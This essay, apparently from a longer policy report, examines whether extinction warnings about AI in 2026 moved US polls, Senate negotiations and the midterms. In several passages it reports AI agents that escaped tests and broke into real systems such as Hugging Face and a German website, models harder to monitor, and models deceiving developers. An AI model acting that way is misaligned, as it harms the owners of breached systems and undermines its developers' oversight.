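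If enough places refused data centres, the shortage of computing power might slow AI development. This would be an accidental and unreliable pause, because companies could build in states or countries that allow data centres. The delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe only if somebody used the time to make AI safer. The votes are good evidence that the local effects of data centres make people turn out against the AI industry, but not that those people would turn out for a testing law.

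### Did earlier warnings put catastrophe on the agenda?

People who favour talking about extinction can reasonably reply to this record that the governors and sponsors could sound calm because others had already raised the alarm. Without the warnings of 2023, there might have been no bills on catastrophic risk to describe as common sense.

The extinction statement is connected to the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois through SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Legislative committee staff cited the statement and the pause letter to explain why the bill was needed, and an affiliate of the group behind the statement sponsored it. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about AI threats. He then set up the group whose report led to California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois borrowed from that law.

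The content of the laws supports the same conclusion. Parents, musicians and people with high electricity bills have no particular reason to ask for a rule about models that deceive their developers, so somebody had to tell legislators that this could happen and might matter a great deal.

But a connection doesn't show that the laws depended on the warnings. ChatGPT had appeared only six months before the extinction statement, and it would have made legislators more interested in AI anyway. The idea of existential risk from AI wasn't new to them either. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed principles, drafted at a conference in Asilomar, that called for planning against catastrophic or existential risks from AI. The legislature didn't pass a bill on the subject until 2024, after the technology had improved hugely. Calm researchers with evidence about weapons and deception might have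 been enough to get SB 1047 started that year.

Researchers could ask the people who drafted these bills what first worried them. They could also count state bills on catastrophic AI risk in the months before and after each big warning. If such bills appeared soon after the extinction statement but not after ChatGPT's release, there would be a stronger case that the warnings helped prompt them.

Even if the reply is right, it supports a milder kind of warning than the one many campaigners defend. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Time* in March 2023 that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built superhuman AI under present conditions. California's committee staff instead quoted the pause letter, the extinction statement and the letter from AI company employees, none of which calls extinction likely. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came too late to influence California's legislators,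 who held their final vote on SB 53 three days before the book was published (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

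## What happened when extinction warnings filled the news in September 2026?

In September 2026, an AI researcher's resignation post made human extinction front-page news. Within days, senators from both parties called for safeguards. President Trump called the danger a hoax. Three weeks after the post, the main Senate negotiations had stalled. Most Americans told pollsters they worried about human survival, but their broader opinions of AI had hardly changed since the spring. Most of the bills Congress discussed were older than the post.

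### Escaped agents and a quiet Congress

The warnings followed a summer of incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to PBS, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

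Washington was already paying some attention. In July the White House was discussing voluntary safety measures with AI companies. Tech Policy Press (2026) also noted a report that it was considering a new watchdog for advanced models, based on the private body that polices American stockbrokers. Framework by Settra (2026) pointed out that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring a "kill switch" in powerful AI systems days after the Hugging Face attack. So an incident could prompt a bipartisan bill without a viral warning about extinction.

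But the bill didn't advance, and by early September Congress had gone quiet. On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May, and that company officials had known for weeks. For *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, Irwin (2026) asked people on Capitol Hill that week whether lawmakers would respond to the incidents. They told her, more or less, that they would let her know if they had something. Several members had requested hearings, and 20 representatives had signed a letter asking for them, but she found no committee preparing a hearing.

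Irwin blamed the calendar as much as indifference. The Senate was in recess until 14 September and had about three working weeks before the November midterm elections, while the House had one. Members were also dealing with a budget bill, a war with Iran and their own campaigns. She expected them to follow voters, who were thinking about data centres and surveillance cameras rather than Hugging Face.

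### The post and the replies

Jacob Coxon posted his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

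This was doom rhetoric, since Coxon led with extinction and presented it as near, but his argument was more careful than that line suggests. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the companies' safety work too weak for the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He didn't think private companies should be making that decision alone.

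Several people still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads work there on supervising advanced models, added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported their statements alongside those of OpenAI's leaders, who had said days earlier that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control.

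Hubinger's figure was his own estimate, not a company forecast. He put the chance of extinction at a little over 10%, so he thought humanity would probably survive.

Over the following days, the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development. AI-related shares fell around the world on Monday, 14 September. By then critics had accused the companies of marketing, although Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)).

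### Why this resignation?

Researchers had resigned over safety before, and far fewer people had noticed.

| Resignation | How the researcher described the problem | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Over 150 million in two days |

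Coxon's post got roughly 25 times as many views as Leike's, though a view means only that the post appeared on a screen, not that someone read it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, published in Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) argued that the difference did not obviously come from Coxon's argument, because more senior people had been saying much the same since 2023.

The three posts differed, though. In his best-known line, Leike complained about a company's priorities. Sharma's letter had footnotes and ended with a poem, and PC Gamer made fun of it. Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns* quotes his statement that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. Coxon named one danger, said who was causing it and gave a date. Supporters of blunt language could reasonably claim his post as a success.

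The letter from 1,100 employees strengthens that claim. Its signatories included much more powerful people than Coxon, and they wrote it after the first incidents, when Americans had already turned against data centres. They asked for help with "pacing", and Lichtenberg counts their letter among the earlier episodes that drew no comparable political response. But one young man giving up his career also makes a better story than a petition, whatever words he uses. Geoffrey Hinton spoke plainly about catastrophe when he left Google in 2023 and drew no similar response, so blunt wording may have helped Coxon but can't have been enough by itself.

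Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had become hostile to the AI industry. Data centres weren't a political issue when Hinton resigned. Three polling organisations found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma left. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict it. If Lichtenberg is right, anger about a more immediate harm made people more willing to believe a warning about extinction.

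Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives more weight to developments in AI itself. He thinks earlier warnings didn't spread because the public wasn't yet receptive. The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics changed that, in his view, so an ordinary resignation drew wide attention. He also points to publicity, since Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and another former OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to share the post, but thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

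Luck may explain much of the rest. Economists call it an *information cascade* when people copy each other's judgments instead of using their own. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether a warning is sound, and each hint is right two times in three. If the first two people both act on hints that the warning is sound, a third person whose hint points the other way should still side with them, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that has the same reason to agree, so a million people can end up endorsing a view because of two hints. Cascades can spread false warnings as well as true ones, so the number of people who shared Coxon's post is poor evidence that he was right or that a campaigner who copied his wording would get the same result.

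### What frightened people told pollsters

Four national polls came out in the month after the post:

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported on 16 September | Risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News, 18 September | Pace of AI development | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac, 30 September | Whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |
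| AP-NORC, 8 October | Speed of AI development | 64% called it "too fast" |

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported the Politico figure, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) rounded it to about two-thirds. In October 2025, YouGov had found that 53% of respondents worried about AI ending humanity. The 53%, 63% and 73% figures can't be read as a steady rise because they come from three pollsters who asked different questions.

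The wording of the question matters a lot here. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 voters from late May and early June 2026 in which only 27% thought AI was *likely* to cause human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can still see a moderate risk of it, and someone who sees only a small risk can still be somewhat concerned. The three results might have come out in the same order even if all the polls had been taken on the same day.

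In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the same question was asked in March, 55% expected more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Opinion of AI had been worsening before March, but it barely changed between March and September, despite the incidents, the resignation and the executives' warnings.

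Views on the speed of AI development look just as stable. The 64% in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) is almost the same as the 63% from February in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71% in May with a similar question. Because the pollsters again differ, these figures could hide a small rise, but a large one is unlikely.

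Fear of extinction in particular may still have risen. YouGov reported on a survey from 18 to 21 September under the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People could easily become more worried about their grandchildren's survival without changing their minds about whether AI makes daily life worse. Many had also decided long before September that AI was moving too fast, so a new warning couldn't bring them to that view.

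Coxon warned mostly about the companies losing control of AI, but after three weeks of news about that warning, the public still worried more about misuse. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. This gives some support to campaigners who would rather start with the threat of terrorists using AI than with rogue machines.

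Support for regulation was very high. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. 30% wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that the public wanted slower development rather than a halt, though most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

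But most of this support predated September. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Campaigners had already persuaded at least the public that AI should be regulated before the extinction warnings arrived, so there was little room for public support to grow.

The warnings may also have left people unsure what to do. On 10 September, a Fortune (2026) reporter complained that Coxon's post was another doomsday message that made readers anxious without telling them how to respond. Research on fear appeals suggests that a warning is less effective when it leaves this out.

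### A widening gap between the parties

In 2023, conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity, at 45% to 42%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. In the survey that followed Coxon's post, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

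The partisan gap began to open before September. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that in late 2024 Democrats were more confident than Republicans that AI would act in the public interest, by 56% to 45%. By August 2026 this had reversed, with Republicans at 56% and Democrats at 44%. Trump's return to office and his support for the industry are a more likely cause than campaigners' warnings about extinction.

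Most Republican voters still supported regulation, however. In the same August survey, 57% of them wanted strict rules on AI, compared with 62% of Democrats. The parties' voters disagreed much more about how dangerous AI was than about whether to regulate it strictly. This suggests that many Republicans support regulation for reasons other than extinction, so a campaign that treats only people worried about extinction as serious could lose some of them.

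### Did the resignation start the Senate talks?

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, held the most important negotiations after the post. Reports conflict about why they were working on a bill. LaCasse (2026), writing for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, cited Semafor and said that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. But the Semafor article, by Gold, described a bill that was already in progress and had gained momentum.

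The Senate talks on an AI bill began before Coxon's post. On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*). At about the same time, Punchbowl reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing one (summarised in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*). Their aides said that the bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Some of the activity that followed Coxon's post would have happened anyway, because the Senate came back on 14 September and Klobuchar had promised to act when it did.

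The other main proposals were older than the post as well:

| Proposal | Before 8 September | After 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar: duty to take reasonable precautions, government audits | Close to agreement in July | At a standstill by 29 September |
| Obernolte and Trahan: published safety frameworks | Already a bill | Sponsors promoted it, but too few members supported it |
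| Hawley and Blumenthal: federal testing programme | Already a bill | Sponsors pressed for a vote |
| Lieu and Moran: kill switch, government shutdown orders | Introduced in July | Lieu urged colleagues to support it |
| Sanders and Casar: ban on superintelligence, pause in development | Announced by 4 September | Sanders planned to introduce it soon, Semafor said on 10 September |

The sources for the last row also appear to conflict. Sanders's office used the word "introduce" when it announced the ban, but Semafor wrote a week later that he had yet to introduce it. He may have announced the bill before formally filing it, as politicians often do.

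The post revived bills and gave their sponsors an audience. Solender (2026) wrote in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the doomsday warnings had renewed interest in existing proposals. Senator Cruz, who had championed the moratorium on state AI laws, called the risk "scary as hell", a notable change of tone.

Yet lawmakers arguing for particular bills used more familiar language than Coxon's, as did politicians in California and the British Parliament. Cruz said the legislation would deal with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar wanted "commonsense guardrails". In a letter demanding a vote on their bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote about swarms of rogue agents that had hacked websites. Thune promised rules that wouldn't hurt America's position in the AI race.

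On 16 September, a coalition wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts together demanded a strong response. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)), described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The signatories predictably included the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. These last three groups usually campaign about faulty products, children and families. They were willing to sign a mild statement about extinction when it came with demands for compulsory standards and independent testing. The letter also mentioned protecting children from chatbots.

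### Why the talks stalled

The senators' draft went further than any American state law. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also discussing letting the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, with a role for the federal courts. This came close to giving the government a veto, though it wasn't licensing, because companies wouldn't have needed permission to release every model.

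In return, the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) listed that override alongside the new federal powers. For anyone worried about catastrophe, a strong federal law could be worth more than the disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois, but a weak one could override those rules and put little in their place.

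The senators had been disagreeing about details like these before Coxon became widely known. In July, according to Punchbowl, objections from Anthropic put the agreement on hold. The company opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek orders against developers, but it wasn't simply hostile to regulation, because it also wanted stricter rules requiring developers to disclose risks publicly. Two months later, some of its researchers were warning that AI could kill everyone. Anthropic's objections show that people who share a fear of extinction can still disagree about how much power to give a government.

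Three days after the post, Gold (2026) predicted in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the talks would be difficult. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had publicly raised concerns. She opposed light rules and didn't want Congress to override state laws unless the federal standard was strong. An extinction warning can't settle an argument like that, because Cantwell could cite it as a reason to hold out for a stronger bill and Cruz could cite it as a reason to pass whatever was available.

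Congress also had very little time. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, described the chance of action before the election as essentially gone. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned to ask the Senate that day to pass a narrow bill requiring a kill switch controlled by the companies themselves. He planned to seek unanimous consent, a shortcut that any single senator can block. He thought a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after.

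By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar had admitted that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said they still had no bipartisan agreement and that he was frustrated. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), Everett and Gold doubted that the senators would even introduce a bill by then. The famous extinction warning therefore produced no federal law before the election, even though the majority leader was already working on a bill and 86% of the public favoured safety standards.

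### A hoax, according to the president

Trump responded on 14 September, writing on Truth Social that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and comparing it to his two impeachments and the investigations into his links with Russia. In another post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also said that the government already had great power over AI companies. Rozen took this to mean that Trump wouldn't sign a bill with new rules, so even a finished agreement in the Senate would probably have failed.

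He was partly right about existing powers. In June, according to The Next Web, the White House had used national-security authority to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide. A government that can do that has more control over AI than most of the proposed bills would give it. But companies and the public can't predict when a president will use that authority, and it doesn't require anyone to test a model beforehand.

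Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was calmer but no more helpful to campaigners. He said that warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that he and Trump were summoning AI leaders to the White House. This continued the voluntary approach the administration had been pursuing in July. The coalition behind the letter to the Senate called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but objected that they went only as far as the companies allowed.

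The timing makes it plausible that talk of extinction provoked this hostility. In July the administration was reportedly considering a watchdog, and in September the president was calling the danger a conspiracy. Lambert considers extinction too improbable to be worth discussing but takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously. He thinks the whole episode was very bad for the AI world because it pushed acceptable opinion there towards the extremes. He expects people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", leaving little room for moderates like him.

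There are reasons to doubt that extinction talk was to blame, though. Trump had already tried to override state AI laws in December 2025. In his post, he mainly attacked business leaders, asking when the heads of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He posted it the same day their calls to slow down made shares fall. Threats to the stock market and data centres may have annoyed him more than Coxon did. Before Coxon resigned, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya had already called the alarm over the Hugging Face attack "another Covid hoax", so people who want to dismiss a danger can evidently do so even when the evidence is an actual break-in.

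Not all Republicans in Congress followed the president. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to lead on regulation. Hawley kept pressing for his testing bill. But several senators said their party's policy lunch on 15 September had barely touched on AI.

### The midterms

Before September, 27% of voters in Jain's survey thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of the electorate thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly, which means that more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction cared more about at least two other issues.

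The subject seemed more prominent by November, when 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But that figure isn't directly comparable with Jain's 6%, because voters can name any number of major factors but only two top issues.

Extinction wasn't prominent in candidates' campaign messages, even though it had dominated the news only weeks earlier. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Politicians can be wrong about what moves voters, but they have strong reasons to find out and spend a great deal of money trying.

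Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that campaign groups backed by the AI industry had done badly, while groups in favour of safety rules had done well. It thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely. WilmerHale expected hearings and subpoenas when the new Congress met in January 2027. Any law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.

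Extinction warnings explain little of that result. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had a war and a budget to think about. The new majority may still pass a law that the warnings helped shape. If it does, campaigners will probably say the law passed because of the September warnings, and that claim will be hard to prove or disprove.

### Too many causes at once

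The effect of Coxon's post is hard to isolate because so much else happened at the same time. The German incident became public four days before the post. OpenAI had just released a model that was harder to monitor, and its leaders sounded frightened. The Senate's recess ended six days after the post, and an election was eight weeks away. Any of these could have made politicians talk about AI.

Irwin's reporting is the best evidence that the post mattered. On 4 September, the summer's main incidents were public, but members of Congress showed little concern. Within a week of the post, senators were competing to comment and reporters were calling a bipartisan bill viable. The incidents alone hadn't had that effect in August, but Congress was away then, and nobody can say how members would have reacted to the German incident if they had returned to Washington without hearing about Coxon.

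The causes also affected each other. Hubinger wrote his statement because of Coxon's, and some of the executives may have spoken because both posts had made it awkward to stay silent. If so, Coxon's post contributed both to their calls to slow down and to whatever reaction those calls provoked in Trump. The incidents also made Coxon's warning easier to believe. A campaigner who repeated his words in a quiet year, without escaped agents or a statement like Hubinger's, would be unlikely to get 150 million views.

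Researchers could separate some of these effects using the dates when members of Congress cosponsored bills, which Congress publishes. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills both existed before 8 September, so anyone could count how many cosponsors each gained after the July incidents, after the post and after the executives' statements. If the numbers rose in July and hardly changed in September, the incidents were probably responsible for most of the added support. A jump between 8 September and the executives' statements would be much better evidence that an extinction warning can win support in Congress than the number of people who saw the warning.
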